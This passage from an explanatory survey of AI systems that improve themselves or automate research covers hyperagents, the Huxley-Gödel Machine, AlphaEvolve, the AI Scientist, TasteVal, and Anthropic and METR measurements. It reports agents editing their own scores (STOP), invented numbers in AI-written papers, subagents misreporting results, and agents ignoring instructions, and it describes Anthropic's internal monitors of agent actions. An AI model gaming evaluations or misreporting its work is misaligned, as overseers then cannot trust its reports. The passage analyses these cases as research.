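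The robot results suggest a difference between the systems that the averages don't show. With the obvious reward function, which rewards height, the robot learns to stand as tall as it can. The hand-customised system often got stuck at this solution, while the hyperagents almost always wrote reward functions that taught the robot to jump.

The hyperagent had no advantage on Polyglot, a benchmark that suited the original prompt. Its score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, while the original system's rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

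### Improvement@k

The frozen-improver row in the table is the ablation that the Hyper Algorithm Design Agent lacked. It suggests that the hyperagents had become better at improving, and Zhang and colleagues tested this directly with a measure they call improvement@k. Take an improver M and a task agent A, and let M make up to k new agents, starting from A. M itself must not change. Then

imp@k = S(A*) − S(A)

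where S is the score on a set of test tasks and A* is the new agent that did best on a separate set of validation tasks. If A scores 0.10 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.35, then improvement@50 is 0.25. Two improvers that start from the same A with the same k can be compared fairly, which is what the first section asked for.

Zhang and colleagues tested the improvers on a task new to them, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They took hyperagents from the paper-review and robot runs and transferred the improver, the task agent, both or neither.

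| Transferred | Improvement@50 in five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Transferring only the improver gave scores of at least 0.55, compared with at most 0.13 when neither part was transferred. Transferring only the task agent worked well once, but the other four runs stayed below 0.2. These results are much clearer evidence of a better improver than the mixed results for MetaRSI-v1 and AIDE² in the first section. Agents from the hand-customised runs gained nothing when they moved to mathematics. Those runs had probably succeeded because of the prompt, which was part of the researchers' loop and not of the agents.

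The original improver tended to change code without first looking at how the agent had performed. Later ones summarised the test results before each change, recorded scores across generations, and kept notes, including one that an earlier change had "over-corrected" and made the reviewer far too lenient. Some also checked whether an agent was giving nearly everyone the same answer, and adapted their plans to the number of rounds left. Nobody asked for these features, but they are ordinary good practice in software engineering and presumably appeared many times in the training data of the language model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

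The advantage of transferred hyperagents was mostly a head start. As in paper review, the first mathematics grader scored 0.0 because of its output format, so an improver that read the results could make a large gain quickly. When Zhang and colleagues let the improvers keep changing and ran the search for 200 rounds, runs that started from transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that started from scratch reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. A grader designed by people scored 0.670. When the system started from that grader and a transferred improver, it reached 0.700, and accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1 to 60.1 percent.

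Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The improver got better, but nothing in the experiments shows that each gain made the next one easier.

### What hyperagents may not edit

A hyperagent may change both its task agent and its improver, including, in the paper's words, "prompts, output parsing, tool implementations, memory and logging, error handling, control flow". The evaluator, the task data, the underlying model, the number of rounds and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed. The stated reasons are "to ensure safety, prevent evaluation gaming, and keep runs comparable".

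STOP's accuracy of over 1,000 percent supports the second reason, because an agent that can edit its own scores can raise them more easily that way than by doing better work. The third reason is more about science than safety, because nobody could have filled in the tables above without a common evaluator. Zhang and colleagues add that every real system has some fixed boundary, if only its hardware and its objective, and that theirs lies further out than in earlier systems. That is fair, since their system can change its whole improver, but people still decide what counts as better.

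In one side experiment they did open up the rule for choosing parents. The search began with random choice, and the hyperagents could rewrite the rule as they went. The scores are averages over paper review and the robot:

| Rule for choosing parents | Score |
|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 |
| Random at first, then rewritten by the hyperagents | 0.491 |
| Designed by the researchers | 0.532 |

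In every run, the hyperagents quickly arrived at versions of a textbook formula for balancing good options against untried ones. They then added bonuses for diversity, recency and other things, and the rule became complicated and sensitive. None of the differences is statistically significant, and there is no sign that the system could choose parents better than the researchers' simple rule.

### A good score and good descendants

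People had meanwhile found a weakness in that kind of rule. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that an agent good at coding tasks will also have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, checked this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*.

After the search finished, each agent's score correlated only weakly with the best score among its descendants (0.285 on SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot, where 1 is a perfect correlation). An agent can do well on the tests and still lead to little further improvement, for example because its code is hard to build on.

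Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent by its clade, which means the agent together with all its descendants:

estimate = tests passed by the clade / all tests taken by the clade

Suppose agent A passed 30 of 60 tests, but each of its three children passed only 20. Agent B passed 24, and each of its three children passed 30. The Darwin Gödel Machine would pick A almost twice as often as B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine ranks B higher because its clade estimate pools an agent's results with those of its descendants, giving 90 out of 240 (37.5 percent) for A and 114 out of 240 (47.5 percent) for B. These estimates correlated much better with the success of later descendants than the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores did, at 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues left out the most closely related test results so that the estimates would not include the results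 they were meant to predict. But each method was evaluated on the agents it had produced, so the correlations come from different family trees.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues reran the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, a 2025 coding agent that also edits its own code. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) credits SICA as the first to do so without a separate improver. All three systems started from the same agent, used newer models than the original experiments, and were limited to 800 test attempts.

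| System | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% |

This amounts to a partial replication of the Darwin Gödel Machine by another team. The system improved again, but by 13.3 points on SWE-bench instead of 30. The models and budget were different, so the two gains are not strictly comparable, but it would make sense for a scaffold to add less to a better model. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead on SWE-bench is only two tasks out of 60. Its saving in processor time is more convincing, since it used 517 hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

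In a longer search on all 500 SWE-bench tasks, the new system raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. Wang and colleagues then tested the improved agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search. It scored 40.1 percent, solving about eleven more tasks than the starting agent (34.8 percent) and one more than SWE-agent (39.6 percent), a leading human-designed agent, with the same model. The paper's subtitle uses the term "human-level", which is a reasonable description of that result.

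The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agents rewrite themselves, but it was Wang and colleagues who discovered that an agent's high score was a poor guide to whether it would have good descendants. They then changed the selection rule by hand, much as Samuel limited his checkers program's swaps after watching it play. People therefore improved part of what the first section calls the improver.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes two later systems that further change which parts humans design. Group-Evolving Agents combine changes from different branches of the family tree. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewer for the agents' code as well as the agents themselves. The reviewer makes an early assessment on each Polyglot task before the full tests are run, so part of the evaluation now changes along with the agents.

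## AI systems that search for algorithms and run machine learning research

Unlike the coding agents in the previous section, which rewrote themselves, AlphaEvolve rewrites other programs. Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in May 2025. Some of the programs it rewrites help train Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve runs on, so its work can contribute to its own next version.

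### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary algorithm in which language models make the changes instead of random mutation:

1. A person writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs any candidate and scores it.
2. AlphaEvolve puts some of the best programs so far into a prompt, along with the person's description of the problem.
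3. Gemini models propose edits to the marked code.
4. The evaluation function scores the new programs, and the good ones become possible parents for the next round.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the same division of labour in a later project, which uses AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations on encrypted data on Google's own chips. A programmer supplies the instructions, the first code and the evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which covers mathematicians' use of AlphaEvolve, also says the evaluator is "typically provided by the user".

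Writing a good evaluator can take much longer than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. This is another case in which human steering resembles design.

Other groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method doesn't seem to depend on anything only Google has.

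### A scheduling rule and a faster training run

Google's data centres have to assign each computing job to a machine with enough free processor cores and memory. If jobs fill up a machine's memory first, its remaining cores sit idle. Engineers gave AlphaEvolve a simulator based on past workloads and had it search for a function that scores each machine for a given job. The function it found is very short:

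score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

Here c is the share of the machine's free cores that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 cores and 8 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 20 | 10 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.0 |

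The job goes to A, because on B it would leave 18 cores with only 2 GB of memory, which few other jobs could use. The formula's last two terms, c/m + m/c, prevent this because their sum is smallest when c and m are equal. AlphaEvolve found these terms by itself, but people built the simulator and decided what counted as waste.

Novikov and colleagues reported that the rule recovers 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. AlphaEvolve has no step that puts its results into use, so Google's staff decided whether to use the rule. They checked it on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, preferred it to a neural network partly because they could read and debug it, and then rolled it out.

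AlphaEvolve also found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, the main arithmetic in training a neural network. This made one important routine 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. If both figures are right, the overall saving was much smaller because the routine took up only about a twentieth of the training time.

The 1 percent saving in training time is real feedback, since AlphaEvolve helped to train the models that will propose its future edits. But the effect is very weak. A training run of 100 days would take 99. Even on the generous assumption that training 1 percent faster makes the next AlphaEvolve 1 percent better at finding savings, it would find a saving of 1.01 percent instead of 1 percent. Only the extra hundredth of a percentage point would be recursive. If ten generations in a row each found a new saving of 1 percent, the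 run would still take about 90 days. Such savings are worth a lot of money to Google, but they are far too small to cause an intelligence explosion. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that each feedback cycle took months.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses of AlphaEvolve, including circuit design. A computer can check and score the results in all of them, but most research has no such score.

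### The first AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, produces whole research papers. The first version, released in 2024, came up with ideas in machine learning, wrote code to test them, ran the experiments, wrote up the results and reviewed its own papers. In its announcement, Sakana AI put the cost at about $15 per paper and acknowledged "occasional flaws".

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested this version independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They had to supply a research goal, a working experiment in a special format, a program to plot the results, and two starting ideas, although they had assumed the system would need only a prompt. Their topic was reducing the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products.

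The system added ten ideas of its own and classed all 12 as novel, although several, such as training on small batches of data, were already well known. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. One of the others was meant to compare four settings of a method but used the same setting throughout. Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers. The system's own reviewer rejected all seven, but it also rejected four of five human-written papers that a conference had accepted.

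Beel and colleagues compared the results to the work of a student rushing to finish an assignment, but they were impressed that a program could do this at all and called it "a significant leap forward in research automation". The test covered only one small dataset and one topic, so the results might have been better or worse on another topic. In August, Beel (2025) still considered the system imperfect but "a very promising step in the right direction".

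Seven papers took 25 hours of human work, not counting installation, or about 3.5 hours each. Fifteen of those hours went into the starting experiment. Writing 100 papers from the same experiment would have made the human time per paper look tiny, a problem Koza's AI ratio also had.

### How people chose the workshop papers

In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe a second version of the system that writes its experiments from scratch. People still laid out the four stages of the work, from a first prototype to ablations. Lovkush points out in *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?* that generating ideas still requires some human-written code as input, but that this code is generic enough to suit many topics.

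Sakana arranged to submit three of the system's papers to a 2025 workshop on disappointing results in deep learning. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. Only one of the three papers scored high enough for acceptance, with 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), people "merely gave it the broad topic" and picked three papers. The later account by Yamada and colleagues shows that they did rather more:

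1. They gave the system the workshop's theme, and it produced about 20 ideas.
2. They changed its instructions to favour practical fields such as finance and agriculture, and it produced about 20 more.
3. They chose three of these ideas, two from the first batch and one from the second.
4. They ran the whole system several times on each idea, read the results, and submitted the best paper for each.

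Nobody edited the ideas, the code or the text. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in the *Nature* version, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, that the selection only saved money, because without it the system would have produced the same three papers along with many others.

Yamada and colleagues are right that the system wrote the papers, but someone still had to find the good ones. Suppose the system turns 40 ideas into five papers each, and four of the 200 deserve to be accepted. Those four are not much use until someone picks them out. Yamada and colleagues say they could have avoided choosing by sending every paper to peer review, but that would only have passed the job to the reviewers.

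Sakana's newer automated reviewer could not have reliably filtered out bad papers either. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy was 66 percent, the same as for human reviewers in an earlier experiment. But it recommended accepting 52 percent of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17 percent for the human reviewers.

Because of the selection, one acceptance in three submissions also does not show how often the system writes an acceptable paper. Yamada and colleagues say they only wanted to know whether it could produce one. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, so three ordinary submissions would have had about a 97 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

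Passing peer review is also limited evidence that the accepted paper is sound. When the Sakana team checked its code, they found an overlap of about 57 percent between the training and test data, which could seriously distort the results. Neither of the two reviews the team published mentions this problem. The team also judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

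More human help may improve such papers only slightly. *Agent Laboratory* (2025) describes a similar system. Researchers rated its papers 3.8 out of 10 on average when it worked alone and 4.13 when they worked with it. They mostly helped with presentation.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked for a better test than blind peer review. A developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances, and reviewers often disagree about the same paper. In a shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the people who wrote it grade the agent's answer. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

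They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One, called Personas here, is about the characters that language models can take on and how well people can control them. The other, TabPFN, is about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It had a computer with full web access, $3,000 to spend on the model, a separate budget for graphics processors, and five days, which the researchers later extended to six. It could hand work to other agents and ask several AI reviewers for comments. The human researchers set the question without hinting at promising approaches.

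| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did the engineering very well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those the human authors had started with. The agents didn't fake results, and the main agent caught all five cases in which subagents misreported something.

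The agents misjudged what to do with their results. The Personas agent planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small tests on data it had altered. It then spent its remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a kind of "'proof by example' fallacy".

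The AI reviewers available to the agents had pointed out many of the same faults as the human graders. The agents' own review step never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach, though both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They also ignored instructions, including the page limit, so the conference would have rejected both papers without review.

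People intervened three times, to fix a bug in the agents' software, grant the extra day, and ask for a more readable rewrite. None of these interventions supplied research ideas, so they don't weaken the finding that the agents could do the engineering alone.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have influenced the design. These are good reasons not to generalise too far, but they probably don't explain the grades, because the AI reviewers found similar faults. A second run of the TabPFN question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way. It found a dataset with a real-world shift, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two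 days, leaving little for the main experiments or the writing.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), an evaluation published two months later, seems to suggest the opposite. It measured how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks, such as selecting training text for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each came with data and a scoring program.

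The model under test describes an experiment but writes no code. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries out the experiment on a single graphics processor and reports the score. The model then chooses the next experiment, and the steps repeat until it has used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked through the same coding agent with the same limits. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared the model with the best human attempt on each task.

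The main measure is the compute multiplier:

multiplier = processor hours the expert needed / processor hours the model needed

Both figures are for reaching the same score, the lower of the two final scores. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach 0.80 and the model got there after 16, the multiplier is 2.5. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly salary.

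The interval is wide, so Opus 5.5 might be only slightly better than the best experts or more than four times as efficient. The result is still remarkable because choosing experiments is often described as the last part of research that people would hand over to AI.

### Why both results can hold

Opus 5.5 is a newer model than the one in the shadow evaluations, but that can't be the whole explanation. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8, the model behind the two rejected papers. Its multiplier was 0.84, and an expert's would be 1, so it was roughly level with the best humans. The same model can therefore be nearly as good as an expert at one kind of research and write a "strong reject" at another. The two studies differ a great deal in what people had fixed in advance:

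| | TasteVal | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Set by people | Set by people |
| What counts as success | A number | A paper worth publishing |
| Feedback during the run | A score for each completed submission | Written reviews, some of them contradictory |
| Data | Training and validation sets supplied | Chosen by the agent |
| Human standard | The best of several experts with the same budget | A paper that took its authors months |

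Models drew wrong conclusions from experiments in both TasteVal and the shadow evaluations. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Fable 5.1, another recent model, rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied by chance, while the strongest human experts measured this in their first experiment. But such mistakes do much less harm in TasteVal, because the model gets a reliable score after every attempt, and a wrong conclusion soon leads to a disappointing one. In the shadow evaluations, nothing forced an agent to notice that it had given up on a good idea too early.

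Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation on four of the tasks by telling two models that a score existed but not how it was calculated. The models had to build their own measure of progress.

| Model | Multiplier with scores | Multiplier without scores |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Both multipliers fell by at least half. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The human experts had also kept their scores, so the right-hand column understates the models' performance. Still, the drop is the most direct evidence that the scoring program, which people wrote, accounts for a good part of the models' success.

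The tasks also called for little invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how new their methods were. Most used or combined known methods, some changed a known method, and none introduced a new component. The human experts' submissions didn't contain any new components either. The tasks could evidently be done well without them, so TasteVal results are weak evidence about whether models can invent.

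Nobody gave a human expert six days and $3,000 to answer the Personas question from scratch, and many experts would probably also have failed to write a publishable paper in that time. The grades are therefore weaker evidence against the agents than they seem. Giving up early with most of their money left was still a failure, though, and more time would not have helped an agent that had stopped looking for new approaches.

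The two studies suggest that models have become very good at searching for improvements once people have defined a score for a research problem, but as of mid-2026 were still poor at noticing when a whole line of research needed replacing. AlphaEvolve also fits this pattern.

### Choosing the question

People chose the research question in both evaluations, a large and easily overlooked contribution. The agents in the shadow evaluations received questions that good researchers had already considered worth months of their time. An agent that had to find its own question might have spent its six days on something trivial or impossible. Jaffe and Sherburn say that their benchmark does not cover picking problems worth solving.

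The AI Scientist came closer to choosing its own research, since it proposed about 40 ideas within the workshop's theme, but people picked the three it pursued. The first version's judgment was not encouraging either, because it had classed all 12 of Beel and colleagues' ideas as novel.

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests this kind of judgment directly. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, a model has to predict which one experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time at its highest effort setting, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic estimates that other human researchers would agree 77 percent of the time.

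The human figure is that high only because the benchmark keeps cases on which people could agree. At first, the researchers' ratings matched those of other researchers 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. If experts disagree this much about which project is better, it is very hard to write an evaluator. Without one, a loop like AlphaEvolve's has no score to improve.

A model could learn to match the researchers' preferences, but it would copy human taste, including any mistakes in it. Scoring each question by how the research turned out would avoid this problem, but someone would have to do the research first, and it can take years to find out whether a question was worth asking.

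## What AI companies say about models that help build their successors

AI companies now use their own models to do much of the work of building the next ones. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that the company's model, Claude, had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May, up from a few percent before February 2025. They wrote that this trend, taken far enough, points to a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", which they call recursive self-improvement. They added, "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable."

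Anthropic's definition requires that people no longer take part in the work, while the one in the first section requires each gain to make further gains easier. A company could meet the first section's definition while people still directed all the research, and a model could meet Anthropic's by building a successor on its own, even if that successor were no better at building successors. Two companies in much the same position could therefore truthfully disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

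Favaro and Clark describe several stages in how AI is developed. Until 2023 people wrote the code, and then they began pasting in snippets from chatbots. From 2025 agents edited whole files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents. The last stage, in which agents build and train new models, is dated "20XX?".

Some news reports made the essay sound more drastic than it was. Anthropic wrote that having the option of a pause would be good for the world, that it would expect to join one if other leading developers verifiably did too, and that a pause by one company would accomplish much less. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause". Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) kept the "if" when it quoted Clark's prediction that each Claude might one day build the next without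 human involvement.

### What Claude does and what people still do

Anthropic's most impressive results come from work in which people set the goal. Whenever it releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. People also supply the code and the checks, as they do for AlphaEvolve. Anthropic warns that the figure of 52 depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, and that real training runs have not sped up nearly as much.

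In a second experiment, which left more to the model, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On a scale where 0 is the weak supervisor's own performance and 100 is the strong model's after training on correct answers, two human researchers reached about 23 in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring. Anthropic calls this direction-setting the only meaningful role that people played. That is true of the run itself but understates the human part, because few research questions come with such a scale, and agents did much worse without one in the shadow evaluations.

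Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment about what to do next. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, showed a model the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the best model's suggestion better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

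These were all moments when the researcher chose badly. At another 127 moments, when the researcher chose well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If a researcher chooses well three times out of four, a model with these two success rates would have the better idea about 31 percent of the time (0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 64), which would make it very useful for second opinions but a poor replacement for the researcher.

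In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* divided the work of making the company's models into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each Claude did, on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, Claude led 1 percent of the work in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. "Led" means that Claude received a broad request and did most of the task, and a person approved the result. Claude did not fully automate any of the work.

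The ratings came partly from Claude, whose ratings matched staff ratings exactly 59 percent of the time and were within one level 97 percent of the time. Staff agreed with each other less often, with two members giving the same task the same rating only 35 percent of the time.

Epoch AI, a research group, separately rated 62 tasks at leading AI companies. Globaia reports that AI already leads in writing and reviewing code and in launching training runs. People still decide what to work on, what to release and how to divide the computing power, with AI only helping them think.

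Even when a person approves the finished work, Anthropic's staff oversee most individual steps through automatic monitors rather than reviewing each one. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's main internal platform. One monitor checks every action and blocks about one in 47,000, and people review the blocked actions within a week. A second monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and further automatic filters pass about 50 of these to a person.

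### Code share, speed and autonomy

The share of code a model writes, the speed of progress, and the model's independence from people are different quantities, and a high figure for one is weak evidence about the others.

Suppose that a research team needs 100 hours to produce a result. It spends 20 hours writing code, 10 reviewing it, 50 waiting for experiments to run, and 20 choosing experiments and interpreting them. Here are three ways in which AI might change this:

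| Change | Code written by AI | Hours per result | Speed | Who chooses the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 | 1× | People |
| AI writes most of the code | 80% | 88 | 1.14× | People |
| AI rewrites one slow routine | 1% | 60 | 1.67× | People |
| AI does everything, with many dead ends | 100% | 200 | 0.5× | AI |

In the second row, the AI's share of the writing takes almost no time, so writing falls from 20 hours to 4. Reviewing rises from 10 hours to 14 because people have to read more code they did not write. Waiting and choosing take as long as before, so the team is only 14 percent faster. In the third row, the AI writes hardly anything, but experiments run five times as fast, so the wait falls from 50 hours to 10. The last row shows a fully independent system that would slow the team down.

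Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If writing, reviewing and waiting took no time, this team would still spend 20 hours choosing and interpreting, so it could never be more than five times as fast. Anthropic reports a real case in which human review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing more code.

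The amount of code is no better a guide to progress than the share. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa, a METR researcher who examined what the figure implies, points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise the output of code only so far. For instance, if engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs a fixed amount of both kinds of work, then free code would let them finish twice as many projects, and they would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise means that AI has also sped up the other work, or that engineers now produce code that they would not have bothered with before. (Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.)

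The second explanation is at least partly right. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, and Anthropic gives them as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The fixes were useful, but they don't amount to four years of progress towards the next model.

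Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, but Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Such surveys are weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions.

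Favaro and Clark consider the objection that choosing the problems, which humans still do, may be the work that matters most. They answer that great new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress consists of making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude does well. They also argue that even if Claude never develops good judgment about research, each person will be able to direct far more work. This is a good argument for expecting faster progress, and the results of TasteVal support it. But it leaves people directing the work, so Favaro and Clark are conceding that Claude would not be autonomous.

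### How METR estimated the speed-up

Counting lines of code is an indirect measure of whether a company's models are improving faster. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tried to measure this more directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between mid-August and late October. They studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

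METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which turns results from many benchmarks into one score per model. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it relies on item response theory, a method that places models and benchmarks on the same scale and works even when no model has taken every test. In a common form of the theory,

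expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If *a* is 0.1, a model scores 73 percent when its capability is 10 points above the difficulty.

METR then looked at how fast the capability scores rose over time:

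1. It placed each model on a timeline. For models that Anthropic never released, it could use the day when most employees got access.
2. It fitted one trend to the models before October 2025 and another to those after. Globaia gives the slopes as about 15 and 29 points a year.
3. It compared the slopes and found that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
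4. It weighed this against the interviews and other internal evidence to reach its overall judgment of about two.

At Anthropic, at slightly different times in 2026, Claude wrote over 80 percent of the merged code, engineers merged eight times as much code as before, research staff felt about four times as productive, and the models improved about twice as fast. Claude still had not fully automated any kind of task.

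The estimate of 1.9 is fairly sensitive to how METR calculates it. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to METR, 1.4 is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, because some of its later progress was then catching up, but it is too low if the other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

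Anthropic's benchmarks are also getting too easy. In the formula above, a model 50 points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 99.3 percent, and another 10 points of capability add less than half a percentage point, so small errors in a score can cause large errors in C. Even a perfect index would mainly measure tasks with clear answers, which are the tasks models do best.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

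METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, and says this is very uncertain. The figure is AI's share of the increase in speed, not its share of the research. If progress is twice as fast as before, for example, AI alone would make it roughly 1.7 times as fast if the causes multiply, or 1.8 times if they add.

In the same assessment, METR found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". The speed-up comes mainly from AI helping human researchers.

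METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, an obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. But the 80 percent figure is a judgment, not the result of an ablation. An ablation would take Claude away from some of Anthropic's research teams for several months and compare their progress with the other teams'. That would be expensive, and few researchers would volunteer to work without Claude. METR instead compared the company before and after a date, and other things were also changing during that time.

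One of those things may have been the training method. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, notes that progress in OpenAI's models sped up by about the same factor in 2024. OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. After these models arrived, the leading models' index scores rose by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Nobody credited that jump to AI agents, which were still too weak. Anthropic's speed-up came about a year later, and nostalgebraist asks why a later adoption of the same training change wouldn't explain it.

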